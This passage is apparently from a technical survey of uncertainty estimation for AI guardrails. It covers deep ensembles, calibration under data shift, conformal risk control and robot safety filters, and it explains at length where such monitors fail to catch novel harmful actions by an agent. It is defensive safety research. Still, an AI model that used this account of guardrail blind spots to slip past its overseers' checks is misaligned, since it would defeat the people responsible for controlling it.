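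Hein and colleagues point out that two common corrections do not help. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant, but the gap between them still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails because the network assigns high confidence to the inputs that should be rejected. Some other networks, such as radial basis function networks, do not have the problem. Each of their scores is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, so every class gets about the same probability far away. A guardrail built on such a network would give a completely unfamiliar action a harm probability of about 50% and block it.

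The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But the same researchers also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they multiplied random noise by a growing factor, the network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these noise images.

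Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise, even when the noise was altered slightly to raise the network's confidence. Its average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to the training images but of other things, it was still 76%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the data. Neither method does much to reduce overconfidence about a novel action that closely resembles familiar ones.

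### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble combines several networks, on the theory that training makes them agree where there are data and lets them differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Five networks are trained separately on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, and their probabilities are averaged. Giving each network a different sample of the data made the results worse, apparently because each network then had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

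Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network was wrong 22.2% of the time, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The larger the ensemble, the less certain its averaged predictions were on the letters.

The ensemble's uncertainty has two parts. Let *p*ₘ be the probabilities from member *m*, *M* the number of members and *p̄* their average. Then

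H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ) + (1/*M*) Σ KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *p̄*),

where H is the entropy and KL the relative entropy. For a harm probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the members, which researchers usually read as aleatoric. The second measures how much the members disagree, and researchers read it as epistemic. Some robot safety filters use disagreement between world models in a similar way.

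If every member gives a 50% chance of harm, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If half of the members give a 100% chance of harm and the other half give 0%, the total is the same but all of it is epistemic.

### Small probabilities and shared blind spots

The split works less well for small probabilities. The table gives three cases for an ensemble of five:

| Members' harm probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
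|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1 in a million, one at 10% | 2% | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Four at 1 in a million, one at 1 in 10,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 | 0.000245 | 0.000216 | 0.000029 |
| Five at 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.000015 | 0.000015 | 0 |

In the first case, a single member causes a guardrail with a veto threshold of 1 in 10,000 to block the action. The members' estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, yet the formula counts two thirds of the uncertainty as aleatoric. In the second case, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the disagreement measured by the formula is less than a hundredth of what an even split between 45% and 55% would produce. An operator trying to detect ignorance about small risks would do better to compare the ratios of the members' probabilities.

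The third case is the most dangerous because, if the true harm probability is 10%, all five members are wrong by the same factor, and neither their average nor their disagreement reveals the error. An average can't exceed the highest estimate, so an ensemble can reveal a danger only if at least one member's estimate reflects it. Taking the maximum instead, as the Bayesian guardrail does over plausible theories, would raise the estimate in the first two cases but not in this one.

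Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they have the same training data and usually the same architecture. If the office assistant's log contains only harmless cases of emptying the temporary folder, every member learns that emptying it is safe. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of detecting some danger. If these chances are independent, at least one of five members detects it 67% of the time, and at least one of 20 does 99% of the time. If the members always detect or miss it together, the chance stays at 20% however many members there are.

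The problem may be worse for guardrails adapted from an existing large model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to be too similar for averaging to help much. Training several large models from scratch would avoid this but is usually too expensive.

### How calibration declines as images change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also rotated and moved handwritten digits, tested text classifiers on unfamiliar topics, and scrambled some of the data in a set of 37 million online advertisements.

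Their main measure of calibration was the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped the predictions by confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a group with 90% average confidence and 70% correct answers has a gap of 20 percentage points.

The methods included a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, dropout, and an ensemble of ten networks. Dropout repeats a prediction many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and averages the results. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points across all types and strengths of corruption. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the corrupted test sets exceeded.

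| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger shifts for every method. The ensemble outperformed the other methods most on the worst corruptions, and five members gave most of the benefit. However, an approximate Bayesian method was best on the shifted digits, and dropout had better Brier scores than the ensemble on the most heavily scrambled advertising data.

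Good calibration on familiar data did not persist on shifted data. Temperature scaling sets its constant using held-out familiar images, so it corrects for the overconfidence the network has on those images. Stronger corruption makes the network more overconfident, so the same constant is then too small. On the scrambled advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than no correction.

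A test on bacterial DNA was closer to the problem a guardrail faces. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 they hadn't seen. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were wrong more than 35% of the time, rather than the 10% or less that their confidence implied.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ResNet-18, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10, and found a similar decline. The ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary test images, with an error of 0.7 percentage points, but its error was about 30 times larger, at 20.6 points, on the most strongly corrupted ones. A single network's errors were 3.4 and 32.3 points.

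The same experiment tested BatchEnsemble, a method that uses fewer computing resources by having the members share most of their weights. Its members' predictions hardly differed, and its calibration error under strong corruption was 30.8 points, close to a single network's. Developers who want the benefits of an ensemble therefore need to check that its members' predictions differ.

### Can one larger network do the same?

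Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, challenged the usual explanation for the ensembles' lead. They agreed that an ensemble does better than its members and that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images. But each member is also less certain on those images. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the members disagreed by almost the same amount on both, so measuring disagreement added little to knowing how uncertain the members were.

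Zamyatin and colleagues' results fit this. Disagreement within their ensemble grew 4.8-fold from ordinary to strongly corrupted images, and the entropy of a single network's predictions grew 4.5-fold.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. The two had nearly identical Brier scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one. Disagreement between small networks may therefore mostly show where a larger network would give a different answer, rather than where data are lacking.

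In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. They proved that if each member has more adjustable weights than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members then measures how far a typical member is from that wide model. If the wide model is wrong about a novel action, enlarging the ensemble brings its average closer to the same wrong prediction.

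Ovadia and colleagues had already doubled the width of their networks, which did not improve calibration under medium or strong shifts. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles to larger networks that performed equally well, which they acknowledge can be hard to train.

Xia and Bouganis (2023) give a stronger reply in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*. They compared pairs of networks with larger single networks on ImageNet. Pairing networks reliably improved detection of images from outside the known classes, while using a larger single network helped in some tests but not in others. The right single network may be able to do everything an ensemble can, but a developer who doesn't know in advance which network that is has a good reason to use an ensemble.

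The reason need not be disagreement, however. In an earlier study, Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. Averaged over nine sets of unfamiliar images, the results were:

| Detector | Unfamiliar images that passed |
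|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62% |
| Disagreement between five networks | 79% |
| Average entropy of the five | 57% |
| Average energy score of the five | 43% |

The energy score uses the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. Disagreement did badly because members that all spread their probability across the classes give similar outputs. Members disagree strongly only when they give high probability to different classes. Disagreement did best on a set of images that had been hard to detect because a network classified them with high confidence. This is encouraging for guardrails, since a dangerous miss is also a confident mistake, but disagreement helps only if the members make different mistakes. Even the best detector in the table missed more than four in ten unfamiliar images.

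### Networks that agree too much

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested whether the success of ensembles with images extends to graph networks in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (May 2026). Graph networks work on linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule or the sensors on a road network, and update each item using information from its neighbours. The study used ensembles of five networks on eight datasets.

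In earlier image studies, an ensemble typically gave the observed outcome about 20% more probability than a single network did. For graph networks, the gain was below 1% when they predicted classes and typically about 5% when they predicted numbers. This gain came mostly from slightly more accurate predictions, with little improvement in the uncertainty estimates. The gains were just as small on shifted data, where good uncertainty estimates matter most.

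The worst result was for traffic speeds on a road network. The average logarithmic penalty was 2.51 for a single network and 2.39 for the ensemble, but only 1.37 for a forecast that gave every location the same distribution. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured locations, scored 0.98. The ensemble was overconfident almost everywhere because its members were overconfident in the same way.

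Vieira and colleagues call this lack of disagreement epistemic collapse. When they averaged the five members' weights into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, which suggests that the members had different weights even though their predictions were nearly the same. Training from different starting weights therefore does not guarantee different predictions on a new case.

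They explain the collapse by the way graph networks smooth their predictions. All members fit the training items, so their differences are close to zero there. If predictions also change little between neighbours, the differences can't become large anywhere that is well connected to the training items. For members that fit the training items exactly, the total variance of their predictions is at most

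(ρ − *E*) / λ.

Here ρ limits how much a member's predictions vary between neighbours on average, and *E* is the least variation needed to fit the training items. The number λ is small if some items are poorly connected to the training data. A strong preference for smooth answers keeps disagreement between members small, whether or not the smooth answer is right. The proof covers only graphs, but an ensemble of guardrails could have the same weakness if its members all assume that similar commands have similar effects.

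### From errors of several percent to one in a million

These benchmarks corrupt images without changing the right answer. They do not cover cases where the right answer changes but the input stays the same, such as the temporary folder after the new program was installed. Every member of an ensemble would give the same low probability of harm after the installation as before it.

The benchmarks also measure errors that are much more common than those a guardrail has to prevent. In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, the ensemble was wrong on 4.8% of ordinary images and 42.5% of the most strongly corrupted ones. Its calibration error on ordinary images had a margin of uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points. If the ensemble had given a 1 in a million chance of error to a large group of images where the true chance was 1 in 10,000, its calibration error would have changed by at most 0.01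 percentage points, far less than that margin.

Confirming an error rate of 1 in a million under one kind of corruption would take about 3 million images without an error. The labels would also have to be very accurate, because a few dozen wrong ones would make the rate look ten times too high. The result would apply only to that kind of corruption, and Ovadia and colleagues found large differences in calibration between kinds.

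## Conformal limits on a language model's worst outputs

Averaging several networks made image classifiers better calibrated, but not enough to trust a stated chance of 1 in a million. Conformal prediction treats the predictor's output as a score rather than a probability, and uses held-out examples to set a threshold on that score. The resulting error limit holds even if the predictor is poor, provided new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

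### From ranked errors to a threshold

Suppose a model predicts how many files a command will change, and the office assistant's operator wants an upper limit that is wrong at most 10% of the time. The standard method, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction was. Here it is the number of files the command really changed minus the number predicted.
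2. Calculate this score for *n* held-out examples that played no part in training, such as 99 past commands.
3. Rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. With 99 commands and α at 10%, this is the 90th.

If the 90th score is 12 and the model predicts that a new command will change 5 files, the upper limit is 17.

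The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the old and new examples would not change their joint distribution. The new command's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 90th held-out score only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of at most 10%. The limit is valid even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model's larger errors make the limit higher and less useful to the operator.

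Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from errors to any loss with a known maximum *B*. Let λ be the strictness of a rule and *L*ᵢ(λ) the loss on held-out example *i* at that strictness. Their method chooses the least strict λ for which

[*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The extra *B* accounts for the new case, whose loss is unknown but can't be higher than *B*.

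For a guardrail, the loss is 1 if it allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability that the next action is harmful and the guardrail allows it. For example, with 1,999 held-out actions and α set to 0.5%, the operator can choose the loosest threshold that allows at most nine harmful actions, since (9 + 1)/2,000 = 0.5%.

The proof starts with a hypothetical operator who already knows the new case's losses and picks the least strict λ that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases within α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is within α too. The real method assumes the new case has the largest possible loss, so its λ is always at least as strict as the operator's.

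The last step works only if a stricter rule never causes a higher loss. That condition fails for the car at motorway speed, which might crash because the guardrail blocked an action. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for stable procedures, roughly those where one extra example barely changes the chosen threshold.

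### How many examples a small limit needs

Even if no held-out harmful action gets through, the formula requires *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. With *B* at 1, *n* must be at least 1/α − 1, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 examples and a limit of 1 in a million needs at least 999,999. If one harmful action gets through, the limit of 1 in a million needs at least 1,999,999. Someone also has to know, for each example, whether the action was or would have been harmful.

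With too few examples, split conformal prediction gives a correct but useless answer. The position it needs in the ranking is beyond the last score, so the threshold becomes infinite and a guardrail would have to block every action.

In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) try to get around this for floods and other events that vary in size. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for tails, to the highest held-out scores and extend it beyond the data. To be cautious, they set the threshold at the upper end of its confidence interval instead of at the best estimate.

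The result depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose 5% of scores are above 10, and the fitted curve has a scale of 1. If its shape parameter is 0, the threshold for 1 in a million is 20.8. If the shape is 0.2, a heavier tail, the threshold is 48.5. An operator who used 20.8 when the true shape was 0.2 would see scores above it about once in 6,300 cases, roughly 160 times as often as intended. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty about the shape, but the guarantee holds only if the interval is right. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic, under certain assumptions. The method also can't help when harm is recorded only as happening or not, because a record of all zeros has no tail to extend.

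### Limiting the average of the worst answers

Language models rarely give severely toxic answers, so these answers barely affect an average over all answers. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead limit the average over the worst answers. Their main measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β, the average loss in the worst 1 − β fraction of cases.

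Suppose people rate 100 answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Ninety answers get 0, nine get 0.2 and one gets 1. The average is 0.028 and the 90th percentile is 0, but the CVaR at β = 0.9, which is the average of the worst ten answers, is 0.28.

Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every answer, so a deployed system has to rely on a classifier's score. The classifier may rank answers differently from people, and its scale has no fixed meaning. Chen and colleagues note that an answer with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study. Their method uses a limited set of human ratings to set the cutoff for the classifier's score.

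For each calibration prompt, the language model writes several answers, and people rate them all. At each cutoff, the method keeps the answers with machine scores below it and records the worst human rating among them. Raising the cutoff can only add answers, so this worst rating never improves. The method then estimates the CVaR of the worst ratings across all prompts and adds a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors. It chooses the highest cutoff such that this total is at most α at that cutoff and every lower one.

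In use, the model either writes answers until one scores below the cutoff or declines to answer, which counts as zero toxicity. If the classifier disagrees strongly with people, the limit still holds, but the cutoff has to be stricter, so the model must write more answers before one passes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models to write toxic continuations. LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote 40 answers to each prompt, and a filter removed poor answers and those too similar to others. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to test it.

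The experiment used scores from the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human ratings of the answers, and versions of Detoxify retrained on skewed data as the machine scorers. Their rank correlations with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct for differences between two related classifiers, which may be easier than correcting for differences between a classifier and people.

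The researchers set β at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and limits on CVaR between 0.15 and 0.35. The measured CVaR stayed within the limit on the test prompts, and the model had to write fewer answers when the machine scorer agreed more closely with the "human" one. These limits required a large reduction in toxicity. Removing the most toxic 1% of cases left a CVaR of about 0.81, while removing 15% lowered it to about 0.22.

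The limits are still very loose for a guardrail. If every answer is either harmless (0) or as bad as possible (1), and the probability *p* of a bad answer is below 1 − β, the CVaR is *p*/(1 − β). A limit of 0.25 at β = 0.9 therefore allows 2.5% of answers to be as bad as possible. To keep *p* below 1 in a million, an operator could limit the CVaR to 0.01 for the worst 1 in 10,000 cases. But with 6,000 calibration prompts, the worst 1 in 10,000 is less than one prompt.

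Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but the theorem for their best-performing version is asymptotic. It guarantees at least a 95% probability of meeting the limit only as the number of calibration prompts approaches infinity. It also assumes that ratings vary continuously, so it doesn't cover harms that either happen or don't.

The two other versions tested have finite-sample guarantees, which this one lacks, but both were more cautious and needed more answers. The simpler one uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it must assign the worst possible rating to the top 1.8% of the distribution, regardless of the data. This alone can add 0.18 to the estimated CVaR at β = 0.9. Reducing the 1.8% to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion prompts.

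### Training the model with its threshold

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a way to limit CVaR with ordinary conformal risk control, which needs neither a large-sample approximation nor a separate confidence level. For a loss *X* and any number *t*, the CVaR is at most

*t* + E[max(*X* − *t*, 0)] / (1 − β).

This is an ordinary average of a transformed loss, so the earlier formula can limit it. The operator must choose *t* without looking at the calibration data.

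For losses between 0 and 1, the method needs at least 1/[α(1 − β)] − 1 examples, even if all the observed losses are zero. Limiting the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (the CVaR) to 0.01 therefore takes at least 9,999 examples, the same minimum as for limiting the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000.

Yeh and colleagues also address the false alarms that a strict threshold can cause. They set the threshold for a network that marks tumours in medical images so that the network would miss at most 1% of tumour pixels on average. The false alarm rate was then as high as 80%.

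Yeh and colleagues' remedy is to include the threshold in training. At each step, the program splits a batch of examples in two, sets the threshold with one half and measures false alarms on the other. It then adjusts the network to reduce false alarms at that threshold. After training, they set the final threshold with fresh calibration data, so the guarantee still holds. Across miss limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, this reduced false alarms by 23 to 42% on average. The same approach raised profits in a simulated battery-trading task by 7 to 23% without exceeding the risk limit. Such training could make a guardrail less obstructive, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples the guarantee needs. They did not test it on language models.

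### One calibration set may be unlucky

The basic conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and it may happen to contain unusually easy cases. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a case with 500 calibration examples and an error limit of 10%, where the true error rate has a 48% chance of being above the limit.

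When the limit is small, the true rate can be several times the limit. Suppose an operator has 9,999 examples and chooses the loosest threshold that lets no harmful one through. This guarantees a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 on average, but there can be a 37% chance that the true rate is higher and, by the rule of three, a 5% chance that it is more than three times as high.

Recalculating the threshold after each new example creates another problem, because each recalculation is another chance for the true risk to exceed the limit. Hultberg and colleagues add a safety margin large enough that, with a chosen probability, the true risk stays within the limit at every sample size at once. Their proof uses Ville's inequality, as did the proof that the true theory stays in the Bayesian guardrail's plausible set.

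The table gives the minimum number of examples when no harmful one gets through:

| Limit on harmful actions let through | On average over calibration sets | With 90% confidence at one sample size | With 90% confidence at every sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 230 | about 575 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 23,025 | about 58,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 2.3 million | about 5.8 million |

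Hultberg and colleagues' method gives only an uninformative answer until it has the number in the last column. For a guardrail, that answer means blocking everything. Hultberg and colleagues tested the method with limits of 5% and 10%.

### The limit is an average over actions

Even with a perfect calibration set, the guarantee holds only on average, not for each action. In the earlier example of a million actions, a guardrail could allow every one, including the 100 dangerous novel ones, and still meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Pasche and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input is generally impossible without further assumptions. An operator could calibrate novel actions separately, but would then need 9,999 examples of them for the same limit.

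The average also includes actions that the guardrail blocks, which count as harmless. Bayat and Jungers (2026) show in *NL2RCtrl* how much this can matter. Their system turns a written request, such as a route for a vehicle, into a formal specification and then into a controller for the vehicle. It uses the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate each request ten times and groups the translations that have the same meaning. It then builds a controller that satisfies several of the most common readings at once. Conformal risk control uses 300 calibration specifications to choose how many readings to include.

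At a limit of 15%, the system issued a controller for 84.6% of test requests. For 13.5% of all requests, it issued one whose specification did not guarantee what the user had asked for. The system met its limit, but about 16% of the controllers it issued had this fault. The two rates are close because the system rarely abstained. If a guardrail allowed only one action in 100, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on all actions would permit harm in up to 1% of the allowed ones.

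At a limit of 10%, the system issued no controllers because even the strictest rule left too many errors in the calibration data. A lack of data was not the cause, since the smallest possible limit with 300 examples is about 0.33%.

### When new actions differ from the old ones

An AI agent can easily violate exchangeability. Its developers update it, users give it new tasks, and it may respond to a veto by proposing something that is not in the calibration set. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a language model should hand a choice to a more cautious model or a person. It calibrates the threshold on a few hundred examples, and its guarantee also requires new requests to be exchangeable with them.

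If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the operator can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration example by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration data, then finds the threshold from the weighted scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this correction assumes the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The correction therefore fails if, for example, a newly installed program makes emptying the temporary folder dangerous.

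Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. If a kind of command makes up 1% of 10,000 calibration examples but 50% of deployment, those 100 examples carry half the total weight. By a common rule of thumb, the whole set is then worth only about 400 unweighted examples. According to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), this loss makes the actual error rate vary more from one calibration set to another.

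The method fails for an action with no counterpart in the calibration data. The new action also gets a weight, and because its outcome is unknown, the method has to treat its score as infinite. If the action's share of the total weight is greater than α, the threshold is infinite too. With 9,999 calibration examples of weight 1, a new action of weight 1 has a share of 1 in 10,000, but one of weight 1,000 has a share of about 9%, so no limit below about 9% is possible. If the calibration process could never have produced the action, its weight is infinite, and the guardrail can only block it.

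Blocking would be safe, but it depends on knowing the weight. Operators usually have to estimate weights from data, and an estimate for an action unlike any in the data could be far too low. The guardrail would then apply a finite threshold with no valid guarantee. Hultberg and colleagues extend their method to changed conditions, but they assume the weights are known and leave the problem of incorrect weights open.

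*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this estimation by using the agent's own probabilities. A policy gives each action a probability in each context, so the operator can calculate how much more likely an action is under a new policy than under an older, safe one. The method caps each action's probability at *k* times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It uses outcomes from the safe policy to choose *k*, starting with small values and stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Searching in this order also deals with a selection problem, because someone who picked the largest *k* that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data understated.

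The cap also largely prevents the new policy from taking novel actions. If the safe policy gives an action a probability of 1 in a billion and *k* is 1,000, the new policy can take it only about once in a million times. If the safe policy never takes the action, the new one can't either. In tests on designing sequences that resemble those of biological molecules, over 80% of proposals became unusable without the cap. Moderate risk limits, above 60%, improved the final designs because the program wasted fewer attempts. The method can help an agent explore, but the risk limits in these tests were far too high for a guardrail against serious harm.

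### Correcting the threshold after errors

When nobody knows how conditions will change, the threshold can respond to errors as they occur. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate used to set the threshold after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used at step *t*, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome was outside the predicted range and 0 if it was inside. An error lowers the rate, which widens the next range, while a correct prediction narrows it slightly. The step size γ controls how much the rate changes after each outcome.

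Gibbs and Candès tested this on daily stock-price volatility, with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005. A fixed α failed badly for some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to the target for all 12 stocks.

Its guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After *T* steps, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (*T*γ).

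With α and α₁ at 0.001 and γ at 0.05, this is 20.98/*T*, which falls to 0.001 after about 21,000 steps. Even then, the bound allows an error rate of 0.002, twice the target. With the step size from the stock experiment, reaching the same point would take about 200,000 steps.

The method would also be awkward to use in a guardrail. At these settings, a single error lowers αₜ from 0.001 to about −0.049, and each step without an error raises it by only 0.00005. While αₜ is negative, the predicted range includes every possible outcome, so a guardrail that blocked any action with a harmful outcome in its predicted range would block everything for the next 979 steps. The long-run error rate is low partly because errors are impossible during these periods.

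*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods and a way to adapt to the size of the change. But the method still corrects itself only after making errors, so it doesn't help if the first error is catastrophic.

One reply is that the errors adaptive conformal prediction tracks need not be harmful. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a planner that avoids adaptive regions around the predicted paths of moving agents, such as pedestrians. A pedestrian who steps outside the predicted region usually isn't hit, but the method still counts an error and enlarges later regions. It can therefore learn from frequent small mistakes long before a collision. The office assistant could similarly predict how many files a command will change and become more cautious whenever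 a command changes more files than expected.

This is a good reason to monitor ordinary predictions, especially if conditions worsen gradually. But monitoring works only if small prediction errors give warning of serious harm, and they may not. When the assistant empties the temporary folder after the new program is installed, it deletes exactly the files that the model predicted, so the method records a correct prediction even though the company loses its only copy of the customer records.

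## Robot safety filters facing unfamiliar actions

Small prediction errors are more likely to give early warning of harm in a robot than in office software, because a camera shows the result of each movement within a fraction of a second and many accidents develop over several steps. A robot can also often replace a dangerous action with a safer one, such as moving its arm back. Some recent safety filters for robots therefore combine an ensemble, a conformal threshold and a fallback policy to block actions unlike those in the training data.

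### Whether failure can still be avoided

These filters have several learned parts. A world model compresses camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier gives each latent state *z* a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the robot has already failed, for example by knocking over a vase. A value function *V* then combines the present margin with the best future the robot can still reach:

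*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take.

Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall, and the margin is its distance from the wall. If the car needs 1.5 metres to brake, its smallest margin in the best possible future is 0.5, so *V* is 0.5. If it needs 3 metres, it would stop 1 metre beyond the wall's position, so *V* is −1. Then no action can prevent the crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

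The filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If the value *V* of that state is above a small limit δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows a fallback policy, which chooses the action that leads to the highest value. The method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Unlike a simple collision alarm, it intervenes while braking can still prevent a collision. However, *V* is not a harm probability and δ is not a veto threshold in the sense of *C*, so counting failures is the only way to find out how much risk the filter allows.

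Developers train the value function and the fallback policy on futures that the world model predicts, because they cannot let a robot crash thousands of times during training. An error in the world model can therefore make both wrong.

### Imagined escapes

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a simulated car that must stay out of two areas. For one of these areas, the world model's training data included no examples of a car entering it. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that area, the predicted images showed the car jumping back out to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the area as harmless.

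A detector that checks only whether the predicted state looks unusual will often miss an unfamiliar action, because the predicted state looks ordinary. Seo and colleagues tested several detectors on a car whose training data contained no failures. A filter that judged only the predicted states classed 44% of the unsafe states as safe. A filter that used an ensemble's disagreement about the step leading to each state classed only 5% of them as safe.

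The problem is a lack of data, and more data can fix it. In another test, the training set had 1,000 careful runs and a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in a crash. With no random runs, a plain filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 50%, no better than guessing, while a filter that used disagreement reached 84%. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%.

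### Treating unfamiliar steps as failures

The filter that uses disagreement is called UNISafe. For the robot arm, it adds an ensemble of five networks to the world model, each of which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a bell curve, whose width represents the noise it expects. UNISafe measures disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

*u* = H(average of the five curves) − average of H(each curve),

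where H is the Rényi entropy −ln ∫ *p*(*z*)² d*z*. This is similar to the entropy formula for image ensembles, but a computer can calculate it exactly and quickly for bell curves.

The formula counts a gap between predictions as ignorance only if the gap is large compared with the expected noise. For two networks that expect the same noise σ and whose predictions are Δ apart, it gives

*u* = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)).

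If two predictions of a block's position differ by 1 cm and the expected noise is also 1 cm, *u* is 0.12. If the expected noise is only 0.25 cm, the same gap gives 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

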